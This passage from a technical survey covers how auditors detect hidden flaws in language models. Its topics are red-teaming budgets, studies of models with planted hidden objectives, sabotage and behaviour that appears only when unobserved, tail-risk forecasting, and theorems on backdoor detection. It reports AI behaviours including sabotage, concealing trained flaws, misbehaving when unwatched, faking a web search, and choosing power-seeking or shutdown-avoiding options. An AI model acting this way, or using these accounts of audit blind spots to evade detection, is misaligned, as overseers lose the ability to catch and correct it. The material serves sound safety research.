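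Prior knowledge also shortens a search. The (nb + 1)/M bound assumes that all candidates are equally likely. If an auditor can use experience to list 50 candidates that include the true trigger 80% of the time, trying those first will succeed at least 80% of the time, whether M is a thousand or a billion.

The audited model can itself supply prompts to test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained a model to give only enthusiastic feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. An auditor chatting with this model has little reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But when an AI auditor asked the model to write messages as a user might, it produced lines such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic", because its training data contained such users. Sending these messages back to the model exposed the behavior.

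### A red-teaming budget

The search mass ε′ is the probability that an input produced by the search makes the unsafe policy fail. With a perfect judge, the number of samples needed for a miss rate of β falls from ln(1/β)/ε to ln(1/β)/ε′. A search that makes failures 100 times more likely therefore requires a hundredth of the samples, although each sample usually costs more.

Suppose an automated judge checks every output and a person reviews whatever it flags. The budget is then

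C₀ + [ln(1/β) / (s · ε′)] · (c + j + f · r).

Here C₀ is the cost of setting up the search, c the cost of writing one input and getting an answer, j the cost of judging that answer automatically, and r the cost of one human review. As before, s is the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and f is its false positive rate. The formula assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes and that ε′ stays constant. If the search improves as it goes, C₀ should include the cost of the samples it uses while learning.

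In this invented example, the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs, each review costs $2 and the target miss rate is 5%:

| | Random inputs | Targeted search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an input triggers the failure | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Setup, C₀ | $0 | $2,000 |
| Input and answer, c | $0.01 | $0.04 |
| Automated judge, j | $0.005 | $0.005 |
| False positive rate, f | 1% | 5% |
| Total cost per sample | $0.035 | $0.145 |
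| Samples | 333,000 | 3,330 |
| Budget | $11,650 | $2,480 |

The search has a higher false positive rate because it favors inputs whose answers get high scores, including harmless answers that the judge scores too high. Human review makes up more than two-thirds of the search's cost per sample, so halving the false positive rate would save more than getting the inputs and answers for free.

The search uses less of the budget than random sampling if it makes failures at least five times more likely. The auditor cannot measure ε′ on the audited policy without finding a failure, so any estimate has to come from other policies with known flaws.

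### What a failed search proves

If n independent inputs from a search produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on ε′, the failure rate on inputs from the search. This bound does not apply to ε, the failure rate on inputs from the audit distribution, because the search may never produce the kind of input that triggers the failure.

An auditor can keep a guarantee by mixing in random inputs. If a fraction w of the inputs come from the audit distribution, ε′ is at least w · ε, so a clean record implies that ε is at most 3/(wn). With 10,000 inputs, half of them random, the bound is 0.06%. The 5,000 random inputs alone would give the same bound, so the targeted half adds nothing to the guarantee, though it may be more likely to find a flaw.

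An adaptive search is harder to interpret because it has no single ε′. Zhou and colleagues use two competing null hypotheses to describe what such an audit can establish. Both concern groups of inputs that each make up at least a fixed share of the population. A group fails if the system's average score on it is below a threshold q.

- The **model's null** is that no group fails. Rejecting it shows that the system has a weakness.
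- The **auditor's null** is that the auditor's strategy will reach failing groups within a budget of m samples and keep sampling from failing groups after that. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

Both hypotheses can be false at once if the system has a weakness that the auditor's strategy doesn't find. The system can then pass despite the weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies robustness only if the strategy is consistent, meaning that whenever a failing group exists, the groups the strategy samples from eventually have average scores below q. With a consistent strategy, exactly one of the two hypotheses is true in the limit as m grows.

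One consistent strategy is to sample at random while training a model to predict which inputs will score badly. Algorithms for finding the best of many slot machines can also be consistent, since finding the worst group is the same problem with the sign reversed. But consistency only describes what happens as m grows without bound, so an auditor can't use it to work out how large m must be.

The auditor can declare a failure as soon as the e-process against the model's null reaches 1/α, but must wait until sample m to declare a pass, because a strategy that has found nothing so far might still find a failing group just before its budget runs out. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before sample m, no valid test can reject the auditor's null more often than its false alarm rate.

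One test of the method used a language model that extracts social circumstances, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The threshold q was 83%, so a random sample of all items would suggest that the system passes. An auditor who samples only from a category with 58% agreement gains about 0.172 nats of evidence per item that agreement there is below the threshold, and reaches the 1/α target for α = 5% after about 17 items. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories, but it learned from the text to sample mostly from those with low agreement.

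In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues degraded a system's answers to chemistry questions. An auditor who knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 observations to detect the weakness. Auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed the flawed system. In all these experiments, a failing group had to make up at least 5% of the inputs, so a pass is not evidence that the system lacks a trigger affecting one input in 1,000.

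### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers can measure how often a search succeeds by planting flaws in models and asking auditors to find them. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams investigate the model without knowing the objective. Anthropic's later *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, inspect its internal computations and search its training data. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts.

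The agent often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. For comparison, four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would produce at least one success 43% of the time. Pooling also requires the auditor to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones.

Two other agents in the project had easier tasks. One built tests for a behavior that the researchers named in advance, and its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it in 88% of runs. The other held hundreds of conversations with each model in search of anything concerning. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person had to find them in the transcripts.

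Researchers published several successors in 2026. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and tests it on the hidden-objective task without access to the training data. AuditBench contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors that it was trained not to admit to. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues used these models to test a small add-on that trains a model to report what it learned in fine-tuning.

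| Task and source | What the auditing agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective (Anthropic) | Internal tools and training data | 13% |
| Hidden objective (Anthropic) | The same, with pooled findings | 42% |
| Hidden objective (Anthropic) | Internal tools, no training data | under 3% |
| Hidden objective (Anthropic) | The same, plus translated activity | 12–15% |
| AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Chat only | about 37% |
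| AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Tools that generate varied prompts | above 50% |
| AuditBench (Shenoy and colleagues) | Introspection adapter | 59% |

The averages don't show how widely results varied between behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues found that chat alone reliably exposed flattery and self-promotion, which appeared in nearly every response, but often missed behaviors that depended on context. In some of the models trained to oppose AI regulation, chat alone never exposed that opposition. The agents also searched too little, often using a tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation, even when it produced useful evidence.

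These success rates are not detection rates in the statistical sense. On AuditBench, the agent submits up to ten guesses and succeeds if any is right. Every model in the benchmark has a planted flaw, so the results give no false alarm rate. An agent that always submits ten guesses would report flaws in safe models too. Shenoy and colleagues report that their adapter often describes behaviors in models that have none.

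In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 different instructions. A researcher given two hours to review the results identified all five models correctly. With so few models, however, the 95% upper bounds are 63% for the miss rate and 78% for the false alarm rate.

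The agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its own reports. It almost always flagged the sabotage when summarizing individual transcripts, but then obscured the evidence by averaging scores over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehavior. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An average is a poor statistic for detecting rare deviations, since ten damning transcripts out of 2,100 are less than 0.5% of the total.

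An auditor who can fine-tune the model may not need to find the trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their responses. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 responses each, did not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. Kane and colleagues then briefly trained both groups on open examples of the bad behavior, updating only a small fraction of their parameters. The models with the hidden behavior picked it up more readily than the controls.

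The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, using examples related to the planted behavior that did not match it. The auditor still has to guess roughly what the bad behavior is, but a list of possible behaviors is much shorter than a list of possible triggers. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

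## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

An auditor who records only whether each output was harmful cannot put the failure rate below about 3/n after seeing n outputs, all harmless. To establish a lower rate, the auditor needs more information from each query than a yes or no, and must also make an assumption about failures not yet seen.

| Method | Information beyond a yes-or-no label | Added assumption |
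|---|---|---|
| Tail extrapolation | How likely each input is to produce harm | The trend among the riskiest inputs tested continues to rarer ones |
| Importance sampling | Samples from a source that fails more often, with their probabilities under both sources | That source readily produces every important kind of failure |
| Activation extrapolation | The model's internal activity on ordinary inputs | A simple statistical description of that activity holds far from the data |

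### Elicitation probabilities

An input's elicitation probability is the probability that a single sample from the policy on that input shows the target behavior. An audit that records only whether each input produced harm can give the same result for an input that would produce harm once in 1,000 attempts and one that would do so once in a trillion, because both can get harmless answers.

Small but nonzero failure probabilities are common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each question 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling. The share for Olmo 3 7B rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

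As in the earlier Qwen experiment, an automated judge labeled the answers, and its errors may account for some of the increase. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge rarely mislabels refusals, or at least Olmo's.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities from a small evaluation to forecast the riskiest inputs in a much larger deployment. Their method has four steps:

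1. Draw m queries from the distribution that the deployment will face, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and a probability of one half has a score of 0.37. Scores have no upper limit, so any extrapolated score converts back to a probability below 1.
3. Rank the scores. About a share i/m of all queries should score above the i-th highest. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores by least squares: ln(share of queries above ψ) = b − aψ.
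4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in the deployment. The score there is (ln n + b)/a. Converted back to a probability, it is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

On this line, every tenfold increase in n divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line puts the riskiest 1% at 10⁻⁶ or above and the riskiest 0.1% at 10⁻⁴ or above. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast continues at that pace:

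| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The auditor would probably have seen no harmful output, but the line predicts a query that elicits it about once in 60 attempts.

The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Its central theorem is that if the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, has a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the logarithm of the share of draws above a high level falls in a straight line as the level rises. The theorem doesn't establish that elicitation scores belong to this family or that 1,000 queries are enough to reach the straight part. Jones and colleagues support the choice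 by analogy with language-model training, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily with the logarithm of computing power.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 chemical and biological topics, all meant to extract dangerous information. For each question they used, they measured the probability that the tested model would answer with one fixed sentence containing that information, which can be computed without generating any answers. They then used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other questions. They tested two Claude models and their base models.

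They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
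| Chance of at least one harmful output in the deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by more than three on average. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within one order of magnitude. The line underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. This is an advantage for a safety audit, because the baseline is poor at describing dangerous queries, even though it describes typical ones well.

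Much of the error comes from chance variation in which queries make the top ten. When Jones and colleagues averaged forecasts over many evaluation sets, the error of 0.8 in the table fell to about 0.4, but an auditor usually has only one set. Increasing the set size from 100 queries to 1,000 also reduced the worst-query error by 0.68 orders of magnitude.

Counting only a fixed sentence as harmful can miss answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer containing a key term. The average worst-query error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half 75% of the time. However, measuring 1,000 queries this way takes 100,000 answers, as many as a deployment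 of 100,000 queries would produce. The method saves samples only if the auditor can measure elicitation probabilities with fewer answers per query.

They also tested multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, using 100,000 different system prompts. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When they averaged over random groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

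These experiments all used the same kind of query in evaluation and deployment, and none included attackers who adapt to the model's answers. The forecasts also spanned at most about three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones spans six.

### Importance sampling

Estimating a small elicitation probability p by repetition takes many samples. With k answers, the standard error is about √(p/k), so reducing it to 20% of p takes 25/p answers, or 250,000 for p = 10⁻⁴.

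Importance sampling draws the answers from another policy, called the proposal, that produces harm more often, and then weights each answer to correct for the switch. Let P be the audited policy and R the proposal, and let h(y) be 1 if answer y is harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate from k answers drawn from R is

p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ)/R(yᵢ).

The average of one term over R is Σ R(y) · h(y) · P(y)/R(y). R cancels, leaving Σ h(y) · P(y), which is p. The estimate is therefore correct on average, provided R can produce every harmful answer that P can. Its variance is

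(1/k) · [Σ h(y) · P(y)²/R(y) − p²].

The variance would be zero if R produced only harmful answers, in the same proportions as P. Auditors generally can't sample from that ideal proposal, but even a rough approximation can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose p is 10⁻⁴ and R produces harmful answers 20% of the time, in the right proportions. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 10⁻⁴/0.2 = 0.0005, and 100 answers from R are enough for a standard error of 20% of p.

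The saving disappears if the proposal rarely produces one kind of harm. Suppose half of P's harmful answers are of a kind that R produces only once in 10,000 answers, while R still produces the other kind 20% of the time. Reaching the same accuracy then takes about 62,500 answers. An auditor who stops at 100 has a 99% chance of seeing none of the rare kind. In that case the estimate will be about half the true value, but its calculated standard error will still be about 20%, so the auditor cannot detect the mistake from the data.

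Angell and colleagues build their proposals by steering. They find the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing requests and partly remove it while the model writes. To keep the steered model close to the original, they can blend the two models' token probabilities or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the queries to choose the settings. The method requires access to the model's weights.

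They report using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to get equally good estimates, including estimates of probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. They checked the estimates against 10,000 plain samples per query. This check is weakest for the rarest failures, because 10,000 samples contain one harmful answer on average when p is 10⁻⁴, and the comparison left out queries where those samples contained none.

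### Sampling without a proposal

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) uses a method from physical simulation that needs no proposal. The audited model begins many answers at once, each with an equal share of a total weight of 1. At intervals, the algorithm groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in harm. It copies answers in sparsely filled groups and discards answers from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight unchanged. The estimate is the combined weight of the answers that turn out harmful.

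This estimate is correct on average however the algorithm sorts the answers, but bad sorting makes it noisy. The main test used a 33-million-parameter story-writing model that produced a toxic ending with probability 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and each run used 14,336 samples. Sorting first by the model's internal activity and later by a toxicity score was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Sorting by the toxicity score alone was about 0.4 times as efficient, because the score is not very informative for unfinished answers.

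The steering method of Angell and colleagues also did worse than plain sampling here. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ from run to run, compared with 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the best weighted ensemble and a theoretical 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for plain sampling. All three standard deviations are larger than the probability being estimated, so an auditor could have learned little from one run of any of these methods.

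Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when an auditor changes the definition of harm after collecting the data. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the old samples. The weighted ensembles that used internal activity were off by about 2% or less. The steering method's estimate was 58% too low because its proposal had been tuned to the original kind of harm and rarely produced the milder kind.

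### Rare inputs and activation extrapolation

The methods so far estimate how often one input leads to harm, but an auditor may instead want the probability that a random input does. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) poses this as a research task called low probability estimation. The study used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, that always output their most likely next token. The inputs were strings of randomly drawn tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. For each type of input, the task was to estimate how often the model would output a given token.

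"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could use only about 65,000 inputs, so plain sampling would produce a given target token less than once on average.

Their importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the target token more likely, then reweight them. Their main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses only ordinary inputs, so it doesn't need to find ones that make the target token more likely. It records the model's final internal activity on each input and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of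 these that would produce the target token.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. Importance sampling had the lowest average loss on every model:

| Model | Best constant guess | QLD | Better importance sampling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.65 |
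| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.48 |

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to how these scores were computed. The loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, and importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no input that produces them. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula before scoring them, but fitting the formula requires true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. Parulekar and Liu replace the loss with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

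They also introduce a method that estimates a tiny probability as a product of moderate ones. It draws a population of artificial activity patterns from a fitted distribution, discards those furthest from producing the target token, and replaces them with altered copies of the rest. It repeats this until the patterns produce the token, then multiplies together the fractions that survived each round. If half the population survives each of thirty rounds, the estimate is about 10⁻⁹.

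Activation-based methods now perform best on the same task without the adjustment. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, the new method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. An auditor worried about missing dangers might accept that bias, but it doesn't guarantee an upper bound. The new method still depends on its fitted distribution, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. All these results concern single tokens from very small models, which are very different from harmful answers by a commercial system.

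### When the tail gives no warning

Tail extrapolation works when risk rises gradually toward the worst inputs. Suppose the policy in the earlier example also has a trigger that makes the behavior certain on one input in 50,000 and changes nothing else. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no trigger input. If it contains none, the trigger doesn't affect the measured elicitation probabilities, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is still 1.7%. But a deployment of 100,000 queries has an 86% chance of including a trigger input, which would make the behavior certain.

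Measuring the tested inputs more precisely cannot fix this, and importance sampling over inputs still has to search for the trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a chosen code is practically impossible, but estimating the code's probability is easy if one treats the codes as random. Activation extrapolation might therefore work when search fails, but only if the model's activations on ordinary inputs help predict those the trigger would cause.

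Ordinary failures can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to deceive the audited model. They estimated that Phi-4 would answer one question about spreading xenophobia harmfully about once in a million times, but would answer its riskiest rewording harmfully 19% of the time. Even if all the other rewordings were as safe as the original, a user who picked one of the 26 versions at random would get a harmful answer 0.7% of the time.

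A sample of rewordings can still predict the risk of others. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded questions to predict how risky the worst of the remaining 70% would be, and the predictions were close. They split the questions at random, so the smaller group would have contained another version of nearly every question in the larger one. Their calculation also uses only the observed shares, with no fitted line, so it assigns zero probability to a query riskier than the riskiest one tested.

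### Replaying past conversations

A developer can avoid some of these assumptions by testing a new model on what users asked the previous one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI takes random past conversations up to a user's message, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and uses automated graders to count 20 kinds of misbehavior. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same graders on its real conversations to check the forecast.

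The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75.

Assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the replay forecast. For GPT-5.4, replay was better in 11 of 20 categories and showed no overall improvement in a prespecified test. It was more useful where behavior had changed, doing better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of 1.5 or more.

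The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 to separate errors caused by the simulated environment from those caused by changes in what users ask. Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

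Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations, but they can replay public ones. When the replays used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose to a factor of 2.44. In 64% of comparisons, the replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

The agreement between forecasts and outcomes does not validate the graders, because the same graders produce both numbers. If they always missed some kind of misbehavior, its forecast rate and its measured rate after release would both be zero.

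Replay is also subject to the 3/n limit. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10%. They propose sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehavior is likely and then correcting for the imbalance. This is importance sampling over inputs, so it can find the rarest failures only if auditors can tell in advance which conversations are likely to go wrong.

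## Limits and possibilities of backdoor detection

A backdoor is a deviation that someone deliberately placed behind a trigger. Models can also misbehave under rare conditions that nobody planted, such as the absence of any sign of testing, but an attacker can choose a trigger that a random sample of inputs will almost certainly miss. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token strings, and an auditor who has no clues and can only submit inputs would have to try a large share of them to find the trigger.

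Backdoor research therefore usually gives the auditor something more to work with, such as the model's weights, and divides the problem into three tasks:

- deciding whether a model has a backdoor
- finding a trigger that activates it
- deciding, while the model is in use, whether one particular input is a trigger

An auditor who finds a trigger can confirm that the model has a backdoor by testing the trigger. Run-time detection can succeed even when finding the trigger and determining whether the model has a backdoor are both hopeless, because an attacker has to reveal the trigger to use it.

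### One detector for every attack

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) ask whether a single detector could catch every backdoor an attacker might introduce by poisoning training data. A developer collects N training examples, and an attacker may replace some of them with examples from another distribution before training. The detector must decide whether this happened. Its average error η is the mean of its false alarm rate and its miss rate, so guessing gives 50%.

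The paper compares four types of detector:

- Type 0 has the trained model and some extra clean examples.
- Type 1 has the training data instead of the model, along with the extra clean examples.
- Type 2 has the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean examples.
- Type 3 also knows the exact distribution of the poisoned examples.

In type 3, both hypotheses are known, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best test. Someone who downloads a finished model is in the position of a type 0 detector. Any limit on type 2 also applies to them, because a type 2 detector could train the model and draw clean examples itself.

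The main theorem concerns type 2. Let k be the number of possible training examples, and suppose the detector knows only that the clean and poisoned distributions are at a total variation distance of at least 1 − b. When k is large, keeping the average error at or below η for every such pair requires a training set of at least about

N = √(b · k · ln(1/(2η))).

If k is infinite, no finite training set is large enough, and every detector has some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing.

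The square root comes from the birthday paradox, as it did in identity testing. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all k possibilities, and the attacker draws every poisoned example from a randomly chosen thousandth of them. The two distributions are at distance 0.999, so a type 3 detector would have an average error of 0.05% after one example. A type 2 detector has no information about which thousandth the attacker chose, so the poisoned data look like clean data to it until an example repeats, which takes about √(k/1000) examples.

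With b = 0.001 and η = 10%, the minimum is about 60 examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements with about two million possible records. For black-and-white images of handwritten digits, it is more than 10¹¹⁶. For ten-token texts, the same formula gives about 10²². Extra clean examples do not lower the minimum, because their number does not appear in the bound.

Universal detection is possible when k is very small. If there are ten possible examples and the attacker poisons a tenth of the data, a second theorem guarantees an average error below 10% with about 27,000 training examples.

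These theorems cover poisoned training data and a detector that must work against every possible attacker. They do not rule out detectors built for known kinds of attack, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that such detectors have succeeded. But they argue that this success gives no assurance against an attacker who has studied the detector. In a toy example, they built a detector that measured the training data along only one direction. An attacker who knew the direction could replace about half of the 150 examples and alter the trained classifier without changing what the detector measured. They also criticize the field for testing almost all its defenses only on backdoored models, which leaves the false alarm rates unknown.

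Limited computing power is a separate obstacle to detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient black-box test can find certain backdoors. For some simple kinds of network, it proves the same about efficient tests that can read the weights.

### A game between attacker and defender

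Run-time detection has better prospects in theory. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies it as a game about functions with yes-or-no outputs, in which both the original and the backdoored function must belong to a known class.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. The rules draw a random input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
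3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f at x* but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger x*, each with probability ½, and must say which.

The defender gets a complete description of the function and can run it on as many inputs as they like, but never gets both functions to compare. Here ε is an upper bound on the trigger mass.

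The trigger x* must be drawn at random after the attacker has fixed f, because an attacker who saw x* first could sometimes make f and f* impossible to tell apart. Suppose every function in the class answers "yes" on exactly one input. The attacker could then choose an f that answers "yes" at x* and an f* that answers "yes" at some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a function with one "yes" at a random place and an input on which that function almost certainly answers "no", so no defender could tell which one it had.

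Real attackers choose their own triggers, so the guarantees cover an attack only if its method would have worked equally well with a trigger drawn at random.

How well the defender can do depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the size d of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For lending rules that approve everyone above some income cutoff, d is 1, because a cutoff can approve or reject any single applicant but cannot approve the poorer of two applicants and reject the richer. Functions in a class with a high VC dimension can make exceptions almost anywhere.

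With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus a constant times d · ε, and never less than ½. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d. If ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can concentrate the distribution on d inputs for which every pattern of answers is allowed, so changing the answer to one of them produces another allowed function.

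### Predict and vote

The winning strategy predicts how the original function would have answered the suspicious input:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and record the function's answers.
2. From these answers alone, predict the answer to the suspicious input.
3. Repeat with fresh inputs many times, and take the majority prediction.
4. Flag the input if the function's actual answer differs from that prediction.

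Each batch is small enough that, at least 80% of the time, it contains no input on which the attacker changed the answer. Most predictions therefore depend only on the original function's behavior, even when the defender has the backdoored function. A known prediction method errs with probability at most d/m when it has m − 1 examples, and voting across batches lets the clean ones outweigh the contaminated minority.

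If d = 10 and ε is one in a million, each batch has 200,000 inputs, and with 2,000 votes the defender loses at most about 0.02% of the time. Checking one input this way therefore takes about 400 million runs of the function. Three million random inputs would probably include a trigger, but the defender has no judge or reference to recognize it.

This defense is easier when the trigger is rare, even though a rare trigger is harder to find by random sampling. For common kinds of neural network, d grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, so for a model with 8 billion parameters the theorem is useful only if the trigger mass is far below one in 8 billion. A random five-token string easily meets that condition.

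However, the prediction method takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, it can replace the slow method and make the defense efficient. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under stronger cryptographic assumptions, that when the class contains all circuits of moderate size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, although a defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

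Some classes allow a much faster defense than predict and vote. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bits, the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. The original and backdoored trees disagree on x*, so they also disagree on every input that matches x* on the questions along both paths. The two paths must therefore include at least 40 questions in total, or the trees would disagree on too many inputs. A random input reaches a leaf 20 or more questions deep in the original tree less than 0.1% of the time, so the backdoored tree's path almost certainly has at least 20 questions. The defender can flag any input that takes 20 or more questions, without drawing any samples.

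Pichler and colleagues extend their impossibility theorem to run-time detection. This seems to contradict these positive results because the theorem makes different assumptions about the attacker. Their attacker can use any pair of sufficiently different data distributions, while the attacker in the game must use a random trigger and a function from a limited class.

### Why poisoning leaves a backdoor learnable

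Language models are so flexible that the worst-case theorems give an auditor little assurance. But most attackers insert a backdoor by training the model on poisoned examples, not by editing the weights by hand, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this restricts them.

Suppose an attacker installs a rule for recognizing triggers by training a model on m labeled examples, some with the trigger and some without, and the model applies the rule correctly to new inputs. The training procedure has then learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with m labeled examples from the same distribution can learn it by running the same procedure. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, an attacker cannot install it this way. This argument does not apply to cryptographic backdoors, because the attacker controls something besides the labels, such as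 the weights or the randomness used in training.

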